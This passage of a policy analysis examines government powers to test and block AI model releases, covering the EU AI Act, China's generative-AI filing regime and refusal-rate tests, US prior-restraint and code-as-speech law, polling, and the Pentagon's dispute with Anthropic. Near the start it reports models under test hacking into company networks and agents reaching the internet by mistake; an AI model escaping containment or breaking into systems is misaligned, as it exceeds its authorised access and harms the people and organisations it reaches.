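Three advocacy groups and several researchers want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter described by Uuk, they asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

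### Whether the Act covers an escaped test

The AI Act may not cover the incidents likely to be investigated, because it doesn't apply to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. In early September, MLex (2026) reported doubts among lawmakers and legal experts about whether the law could deal with hacking by models still being tested. If the exemption applies, the EU may be unable to use its strongest powers in response to the most alarming incidents of the year.

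The Commission may have a way around this. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some of the models involved were also on sale, and a developer's duty to assess a model continues after release. If a version of a model broke into a company's network during a test, that is relevant evidence about the version customers use.

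The developers can answer that the agents in the tests had tools, internet access and instructions that ordinary customers never get, and that some safeguards were off, so the public version might be much less dangerous to customers. On that view, the tests revealed bad security at the laboratories, and the EU could require better containment without restricting a product that hadn't caused the problem. The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers wrote that exception for planned trials rather than accidental escapes, so a court would have to decide whether it covers an agent that reaches the internet by mistake.

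### China's filing system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A bank that uses a model only to summarise its own documents doesn't need to file, and neither does a university that studies a model in a laboratory.

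Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The phrase comes from older Chinese internet rules and is broad enough to include an ordinary chatbot. The regulator's broader draft from April 2023 would have required an assessment for every generative AI product offered to the public.

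The measures describe a filing rather than a licence, which matters legally because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create licences through their own rules. Under the general rules on algorithms, a company files within ten working days of launching a service, and the regulator has 30 working days to respond. This kind of filing resembles notification in the EU.

For generative AI, however, the regulator created a second procedure, which Chinese lawyers call large-model filing. Companies complete it before they open a service to the public. The provider applies to the CAC's office in its province with a report on its own security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the application and tests the model, then sends the case to the national CAC, which decides. A company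 that only builds an app on another provider's filed model follows an easier procedure and registers with the local office.

This is in effect prior approval, since the service can't open until officials agree. As in the United States, officials did this without a law that openly required a licence, although China's procedure is much more regular. The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and if the CAC doesn't respond, the company doesn't get a number and can't launch.

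After release, the regulator can also inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. It can order corrections, and it can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to block it.

### The Chinese test questions

The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets pass marks that first appeared in a February 2024 technical document. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but companies follow it because regulators use it to judge applications.

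| Test | Questions the developer must prepare | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

In the last two tests, each with a sample of 300 questions, a model can answer no more than 15 that it should refuse and refuse no more than 15 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything that mentions politics. The model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

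The first group of risks concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image and promoting separatism, as well as terrorism, violence and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as the theft of trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine. People in any country might want some of these tests, but one pass mark covers all 31 risks, and a company can't take the privacy test without the political one.

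The standard mainly covers what a model writes rather than what it could help someone do. A 90% pass mark makes sense for embarrassing or offensive answers, which each do limited harm. It would be far too low for questions about biological weapons, because a model could pass while giving dangerous help on one request in ten. Passing the Chinese test therefore isn't evidence that a model is safe in the sense that Britain's AISI or the EU's AI Office would mean.

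Officials also run their own tests, in addition to the developer's. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from the CAC's local offices were asking models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot large batches of questions. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The officials also reviewed training data and safety procedures.

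In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The filing rules aren't the only possible cause, because models also learn from censored Chinese websites, but the rules give developers a strong reason not to correct the pattern.

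### How far an approval power can reach

The consequences of testing political content depend on what officials can do with the result. CAISI measured political narratives in DeepSeek's models, and readers who thought that an odd thing to measure could ignore the finding. But a company that fails the CAC's questions can't open its service, so the public can't try it and reach a different judgment.

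An approval power can therefore extend to whatever officials include in the test. China's political questions are an intended part of its system, since the Interim Measures openly require providers to uphold core socialist values. In a country with different laws, a more realistic worry is that officials would first test for risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, then add other subjects without needing new powers.

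The EU isn't entirely free of this risk. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include negative effects on fundamental rights and "society as a whole", which could cover a lot of speech. The Code of Practice is more specific, but its list of main risks includes harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A future Commission might consider a model manipulative because it argued persuasively for an unpopular cause. The developer could sue and rely on freedom of expression, which EU law protects. It could also usually keep offering the model until the Commission acted, whereas a Chinese developer could not offer its model while it argued its case.

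### Delay and its effect on Chinese developers

Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, is one of the clearest examples of delay. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later. Several other Chinese companies opened their chatbots in the same period. The approval process can't explain the whole gap, because the Interim Measures weren't final until July and Baidu was still improving a new product with a limited group of users. But the launches came about two weeks after the measures took effect, so the companies had evidently been waiting for the regulator.

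Later applicants also described long waits. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked others in the industry what to change and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months.

Unrelated disputes can also delay approvals. In June 2025, during a trade conflict between China and the United States, the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up an application from Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on iPhones in China. The CAC never has to explain a delay, so outsiders can't tell whether the models had a problem, and the agency can use delays for almost any purpose.

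The system hasn't kept most services off the market. The CAC's figures show 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and 611 by 1 November 2025. Another 306 apps and features had registered locally by then. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the strict wording of Chinese AI rules hides a fairly lenient approach, because the government also wants the industry to grow.

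The filing system also did not stop Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 showed. American controls on chip exports could account for much of the remaining gap. The filing rules leave developers free to train models, use them internally and sell them abroad, so they delay Chinese customers' access to a product more than they delay research.

The CAC publishes the names of services it has accepted, but not how many it refused, how long each applicant waited or how many small companies gave up before applying. Without those numbers, nobody outside the agency can calculate how often it blocks harmless services or compare the loss from doing so with the harm it prevents.

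## Blocking the publication of research, code and model weights

The order that took Fable 5 offline would have achieved little if Anthropic had published the model's weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Officials who want to keep weights or a scientific paper from the public therefore have to act before publication, when the evidence of danger is weakest because nobody has yet used either to do harm.

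A government ban on speech before it is published is called a prior restraint, and American courts distrust this kind of ban most. Because the public can't see what officials suppressed, few people may ever find out that a ban was a mistake. Officials also can't undo publication if they were wrong to allow it.

### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the government obtained court orders to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court lifted the ban on 30 June, 17 days after the first article, by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, usually called the Pentagon Papers case. In a short joint opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. All nine justices also wrote separately, so lawyers have had to infer from those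 opinions what would meet that burden.

Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice William Brennan was stricter and wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something like the loss of a troop ship at sea. He objected that the government had described only what publication "could" or "might" do. Justice Byron White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he sided with the newspapers, partly because Congress had passed no law authorising such a ban. He added that the government could still prosecute them afterwards.

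Stewart's standard is much harder to meet than the blocking rule, which multiplies the chance of harm by its size. In the earlier example, a model that failed its test had a 16% chance of being dangerous, and an agency could justify blocking it if the harm was large enough. Under Stewart's standard, the agency could not block it however large the harm, because the damage has to be nearly certain.

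Eight years later a federal judge came closer to the blocking rule. The case began in February 1979, when an editor of *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy. On 1 March the department's general counsel asked the magazine not to publish it, and the next day another official offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine refused on 7 March, and the government sued.

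On 9 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication of the magazine article at issue in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. On 26 March he offered both sides a panel of mediators, and when that failed he issued a preliminary injunction. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because the article contained technical information that a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, specifically restricted. He also relied on a "disparity of risk", since wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe a cherished right, but wrongly ruling against the government might help to cause a nuclear war.

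That reasoning is appealing for a hydrogen bomb, but a regulator could apply it to almost any AI model by naming a large enough catastrophe. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support government approval of AI releases, yet they concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint over a speculative risk, even an existential one. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government could point to bombs that had already exploded, but Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration for AI.

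The injunction failed to keep the secret. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to identify published sources for it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. After a newspaper published another letter that described the bomb, the government gave up. An appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, 203 days after Warren's first order, and the magazine ran the article in November. By its own account in *The 'secret' revealed*, it had changed nothing. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right.

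### What a licensing board must do

A government can also require everyone to submit their work for approval, as American film censors once did. In Baltimore, Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without sending it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the film would have passed, but convicted him for not asking. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices unanimously reversed his conviction. They accepted that a state could require advance submission, but only with three safeguards:

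- The censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The exhibitor doesn't have to prove that it does.
- The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any ban before a judge rules must be as brief as possible.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

The justices worried that people whose job is to censor will be less sensitive to free speech than a judge. Maryland's highest court had overruled the censors in all three reported cases. Exhibitors probably appealed only when they had a good chance of winning, so this doesn't show that the censors were usually wrong. In the one case with known dates, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for a final one, and by then a new film may have lost most of its audience. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago procedure under which 50 to 57 days could pass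 before the city went to court.

In the earlier example of prior approval, the agency had Wren's test results on 24 May and allowed the release on 20 July, also 57 days later. If the *Freedman* rules applied to models, the agency would have had to either take Alder to court or allow the release well before then.

It's unclear whether the *Freedman* safeguards would apply. Brennan wrote the *Freedman* opinion, but in the Pentagon Papers case he pointed out that it allowed short bans only because obscenity has no constitutional protection. For protected speech, he thought even a short ban needed proof of disaster. On the other hand, courts exempt some licensing schemes from the safeguards if officials ignore the content of the speech, as when a city issues permits for events in a park. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat approval of AI releases as a licensing scheme. They think it could survive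 if the law set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed appeals to a court and put the burden of proof on the government.

### Whether source code is speech

This matters only if the First Amendment covers what the government wants to restrict. In the 1990s, American export rules treated encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish either his encryption program, Snuffle, or his paper about it, so he sued, and he won.

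In 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein, holding that Snuffle's human-readable source code was speech because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court deliberately left out object code, the version that computers run. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the dispute ended without a new ruling, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, although other judges often cite it.

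Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law, according to *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code was protected but added that judges should also consider what the code does. A third court took this approach in 2001 to a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

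The latest case concerns a 2018 New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give code for 3D-printing a firearm to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The Texas company Defense Distributed sued, and the Third Circuit ruled against it on 12 February in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Ghost Gun Design Ban Upheld in Coding-as-Speech Case* (2026), the company had told the judges too little about its code for them to decide whether the First Amendment protected it. The court refused a rehearing on 10 April (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more".

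If the Third Circuit's approach prevails, anyone who claims a right to publish code will have to show how people use it to communicate. An encryption researcher can easily do that, but a developer would have more trouble doing it for model weights stored as a file of several hundred billion numbers.

### Whether model weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are closer to object code than to source code because they instruct a machine and even an expert can't read them. He accepts that weights can teach people something about a model, but borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply that people can also learn a lot about a padlock by taking it apart. If that made padlocks speech, Kerr argues, everything would be speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment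 Problem*, which defends a California safety bill, adds that nobody writes weights, since a training process produces them.

More recent work mostly agrees. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) classifies sharing weights as conduct.

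The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't by itself show that the government can block their publication. An e-book file is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read without a computer, yet the government can't ban the book by banning the file. A better reason to treat weights differently is that an e-book file produces a particular text that an author wrote, while what weights produce depends on what somebody asks. The Lawfare scholars make this point about a model's answers, which they don't regard as messages from the developer or the user.

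But people also have a right to receive information. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on that right to argue that Americans may read a model's output regardless of who or what wrote it. He also compares developers to editors, because they choose the training data and the guardrails. Salib would give a model's answers only the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. Either view could help someone who publishes weights, because people need the weights to run the model. Rozenshtein himself accepts that the government couldn't ban a video game just because it consists of object code.

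He answers that most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. This is a good answer for ChatGPT, but not for a model whose developer publishes the weights without hosting it, or for a hospital that can't send patient records to another company. Researchers who study how a model works inside also need the weights. And his answer would be much weaker if the government also restricted the hosted version.

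The outcome of a case would depend largely on how the court classified the restriction.

| How a court might see it | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Publishing weights isn't speech | A rational reason for the rule |
| The rule targets what the model can do | An important goal unrelated to suppressing speech, and no more restriction of speech than the goal requires |
| The rule targets what the model writes | A compelling goal and a narrowly drawn rule |
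| The rule bans a research paper | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

A rule against publishing the weights of models that can break into networks on their own would probably belong in one of the first two rows, and the government would have a good chance of winning. A rule aimed at biological weapons is harder to place, because testers judge that danger from the text a model writes. Mark and Scher think the government could win even if a court put that rule in the third row. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups to settle disputes peacefully, without requiring the government to prove that the groups were about to attack. The government would almost certainly lose if it blocked weights because officials disliked a model's politics.

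*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats whether weights are speech as an open question, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This seems sensible, since the *Freedman* safeguards would place little burden on an honest agency. Without them, a court that later decided weights were speech might strike down the whole system.

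### Exemptions for published material

Under current export rules, most attempts to control published weights would fail before a court had to consider the First Amendment. Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations exempts most published software and technology, where "published" means available to the public without limits on further distribution. The Biden administration's rule on weights, which the Trump administration dropped, covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

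Under that rule, Alder could have needed a licence to send Wren's weights to one engineer in Brazil but not to publish them online. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares this to restricting access to a factory while "the blueprints are posted online". It is less clear whether the department could use an "is informed" letter to stop a developer that was about to publish. The weights would still be unpublished, but the exemption exists so that people don't need a licence to publish.

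Harvard Law Review wrote that section 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" from the June order. That seems optimistic, because nobody could download either model. Anthropic would have had to argue both that its users never receive the model and that it had published the model to them.

The Commerce Department wrote the exemption and can narrow it. In 2020 it kept control of certain files for making guns even when people post them on the internet. It could write a similar exception for dangerous weights. If a developer then sued, a court could decide whether weights are speech.

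Congress wrote a second exemption, the Berman Amendment, which the department can't change. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president can restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency, but the amendment forbids using that power against "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied on it to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Legion LegalTech cited the amendment against the June order, although the order was based on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such limit.

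The amendment might protect published weights better than a chatbot's answers, because the Treasury reads it as covering only materials that already exist. Weights exist before anyone downloads them, while a chatbot writes its answer after the customer asks. But a court would still have to accept that weights are informational.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Officials have sometimes asked researchers to hold back their work instead of ordering them to. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing encryption methods that the NSA, which breaks other countries' codes, would have preferred to keep secret. The government first tried compulsion, issuing a secrecy order in 1978 that barred George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, from discussing an encryption device he had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within months, after protests.

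The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education brought researchers and the NSA together in a study group, which in February 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Many researchers sent their papers to the NSA, and by most accounts it objected to few of them. This could mean that the arrangement worked well, or that researchers with sensitive results didn't send them in. No court ruled on the arrangement, because the NSA had not issued any orders.

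A dispute in 1989 exposed its main weakness. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a copy had already reached John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed restrictions on cryptography, and he posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

### The bird-flu papers

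In 2011 two laboratories modified the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. On 20 December the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

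The board could not enforce this, but both journals waited. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

On 30 March the American board reversed its advice after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die, and the board heard that the findings could help health workers watch for dangerous mutations. Officials had also found no workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

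The Dutch government had a stronger power. It decided that sending Fouchier's paper to an American journal was an export under European rules on technology with military uses, and that he needed a licence. He applied under protest and received one on 27 April. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a Dutch court ruled for the government, because the work had a practical aim and so did not qualify for the exemption for basic research. In July 2015 an appeals court annulled that judgment on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

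### What the restraints achieved

| Work | What officials used | Delay | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | Court orders | About two weeks | The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers |
| *The Progressive*'s article | A request, then a court order | 203 days under court order | Other people published the secret |
| Merkle's paper | A request | Unclear | Gilmore posted a copy |
| Kawaoka's paper | Advice | Over four months after the board's advice | The board changed its mind |
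| Fouchier's paper | Advice and a licence requirement | About six months after the board's advice | The board changed its mind and the Dutch granted a licence |

In the bird-flu case, the American board's advice delayed publication for longer than the Dutch licence did. The licence took only days, because most of the argument had already happened, but the lawsuit over it lasted until 2015. The board could change its advice easily because it had no order to defend in court. However, the US government funded both laboratories, so their researchers had more reason to follow the advice than researchers without US funding would have had.

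Voluntary restraint works best when only a few people know the secret and all of them fear what would happen if it got out. Mark and Scher describe how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding nuclear research in 1940. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite's properties, gave up on it and never obtained enough heavy water to use instead. By contrast, the editors of *The Progressive* thought the danger was government secrecy, so a government request would not have persuaded them.

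Leaks by people who were not under restraint ended two of these restraints. The injunction bound the magazine but not the physicists at Argonne, and Gilmore posted Merkle's paper against Merkle's wishes. Fouchier had also described his main result at a conference before the board reviewed it, so delaying publication could keep only the details secret.

Nobody knows whether the delays prevented any harm. There is no public sign that anyone has used the bird-flu papers to make a weapon, which suggests that publishing them was not immediately disastrous but doesn't show that it carried no risk.

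A delay is worth its cost only if officials are likely enough to learn something during it. Suppose publishing Wren's weights would bring users $10 million in benefits a month, but has a 5% chance of doing $2 billion of net harm. A six-month delay would cost $60 million. If testers were sure to discover the danger in that time, and Alder then kept the weights private, the delay would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, which is more than it cost. If testers had only a 50% chance of discovering the danger, the delay would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, which is less than it cost, so Alder should publish now.

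### How weights differ from papers

The best reason to treat some model weights more strictly than any paper is that someone who downloads a model needs only enough computing power to run it. A reader of Morland's article would still have needed a large nuclear industry to build a bomb, and a reader of Fouchier's paper would have needed a laboratory and some skill.

Weights are also easier to keep secret than designs or methods. Morland said he had worked out the bomb's design from unclassified sources, and a scientist can explain a method in conversation. Nobody could work out Wren's weights from public sources or a conversation, so Alder mainly has to protect a file. But a rival can train a similar model without seeing Wren. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes models with public weights catching up with closed ones within a few months, so a ban on one developer may not delay similar models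 for long. Those months could still be useful if companies used them to fix the flaws that Wren can find.

The flu board could recommend cutting the dangerous details and publishing the rest. A developer can't do this reliably with weights, because users can retrain a model to restore much of what the developer trained out. The developer can instead host the model, which gives most customers what they want and keeps the file private, an option with no real equivalent for papers. If Alder hosted Wren for six months before publishing the weights, officials could learn from actual use before allowing a release they couldn't reverse. *Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing weights in tiers as developers demonstrate safety, while *Responsibility follows control* would rarely block publication.

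A company that hosts a model can also watch for misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to stop abuse, and it opposes export controls.

The bird-flu researchers needed two journals to publish their work, and both cooperated with the board. But a developer can post weights on any of several websites in different countries, and many of the leading models with public weights come from China, where an American ban on publication has no force. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reported that the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models in July 2026. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that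 Anthropic did not sign but also opposed a blanket ban.

To keep Chinese weights out, the government would have to stop Americans from downloading them. A court might compare that to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. The government could reply that some models, unlike pamphlets, can break into computer networks, but it would then have to show that the particular model it wanted to block could do so.

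## Why people who accept testing may resist a power to block

Most Americans who accept testing would also let the government block a dangerous model. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) put three proposals to 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Making companies publish their safety-test results and requiring independent review before deployment each had 89% support, and 81% supported giving the federal government authority to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". So between 8% and 19% of adults would accept published tests but oppose a power to block. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows little difference between the parties, with 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supporting the power.

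The question made the power easy to support because it assumed someone had already found a risk and offered no "unsure" option. When Verasight also asked who should have the final say if the government and an AI company disagree about safety, only 49% chose the government, while 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Many people apparently want dangerous models stopped but hesitate to let officials decide which ones are dangerous.

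The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, recruited from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June. Most of its questions gave an argument for each side.

| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Companies must publish safety-test results | 89% | 11% |
| Verasight | Government may block a system found to pose a risk | 81% | 19% |
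| AI Policy Institute | Government tests models before release | 59% | 23% |
| AI Policy Institute | Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| AI Policy Institute | Required review, rather than voluntary | 65% | 22% |
| AI Policy Institute | Review like that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |

In the second poll, plain testing was the least popular proposal, the opposite of what one would expect if people accepted testing and resisted control. The wording may explain this, since the testing question included a warning about government influence over private companies. But "required review" is not quite a veto, because voters were told that companies would have to submit their models, not what would happen to a model that failed. Required review was less popular among younger voters. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that only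 50% of those aged 18 to 34 preferred it.

Other polls found similar majorities. In a survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test models before release, but only 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies to, according to Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*.

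The resistance therefore comes mainly from industry and some officials. Public support might be weaker than it looks, because none of these questions covered whether people would accept losing a model they already used.

### How companies and officials changed their positions

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By July 2026, after the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, he supported government testing if it was understandable, fair and quick. OpenAI had far more competition in 2025 than in 2023, and the federal government had turned against regulation, so he could have changed his mind on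 the merits or followed his company's interests.

The Trump administration has held several positions at once. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, compared reviewing AI models to approving new drugs, but the June executive order disclaimed licensing. David Sacks reportedly helped stop the May draft over fears of licensing, and 23 days later he was defending the order that took Fable 5 offline.

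Anthropic had supported state laws that require developers to publish their safety practices. In a June 2026 essay, its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that this was no longer enough and that models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed" by the government, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for this power together with safeguards against its misuse.

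### Favouritism and retaliation

Officials with the power to block a release could use it to punish a company that has annoyed them, and they could do this by delaying approval without ever refusing it. If Alder expected to earn $5 million a day from its model Wren, an agency that took ninety days longer to review Wren than a friendlier company's model would cost Alder $450 million. Officials could also justify a delay or refusal by citing national security, a claim outsiders can rarely check.

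The main evidence for this fear is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The company was part of a $200 million AI contract awarded in July 2025, but its terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. He used two statutes, and Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either.

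Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck one down on 27 August as unconstitutional retaliation. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

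On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument. The Pentagon had hired Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons. According to the majority, Hegseth acted only when the company rejected his contract term.

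This timeline is good evidence that the refusal set off the designation, but weaker evidence about why Hegseth went so far. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. The government's best answer is that contractors might still have built Claude into military systems. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

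The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not address retaliation because she thought the statute covered only hostile actors who use deception. The majority read it to cover even a supplier with no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that openly stated contract terms can now count as a security risk. The majority's reading may matter more than Hegseth's motive to a company worried about government power, because officials acting in good faith could also use it.

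Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, although the judges disagree about an official's reason for a single decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, but the request was still pending in early December.

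The designation did not block the release of any model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic launched Fable 5 three months later. A customer can also turn down a supplier for reasons that a regulator couldn't lawfully use. The courts have not settled whether the designation was retaliation, since one judge found that it was and two found that it wasn't.

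The case does show that officials were willing to use a rarely invoked security law against an American company within days of a policy dispute. It also shows how slowly courts reach a final judgment. Lin ruled 177 days after the designation, and the appeals court ruled 206 days after it. A developer whose release was blocked for that long could lose much of the model's commercial life even if it won its case.

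Supporters of a power to block can reply that Hegseth and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted without one, using laws that Congress had not written for AI releases. Officials will keep those laws whether or not Congress passes a new one, and a statute with published standards would at least give judges something to measure a decision against. This reply is strong if the statute also stops officials from using the older powers to control releases. Otherwise, the statute would just add to the powers a vindictive official could use.

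### Protection of established companies

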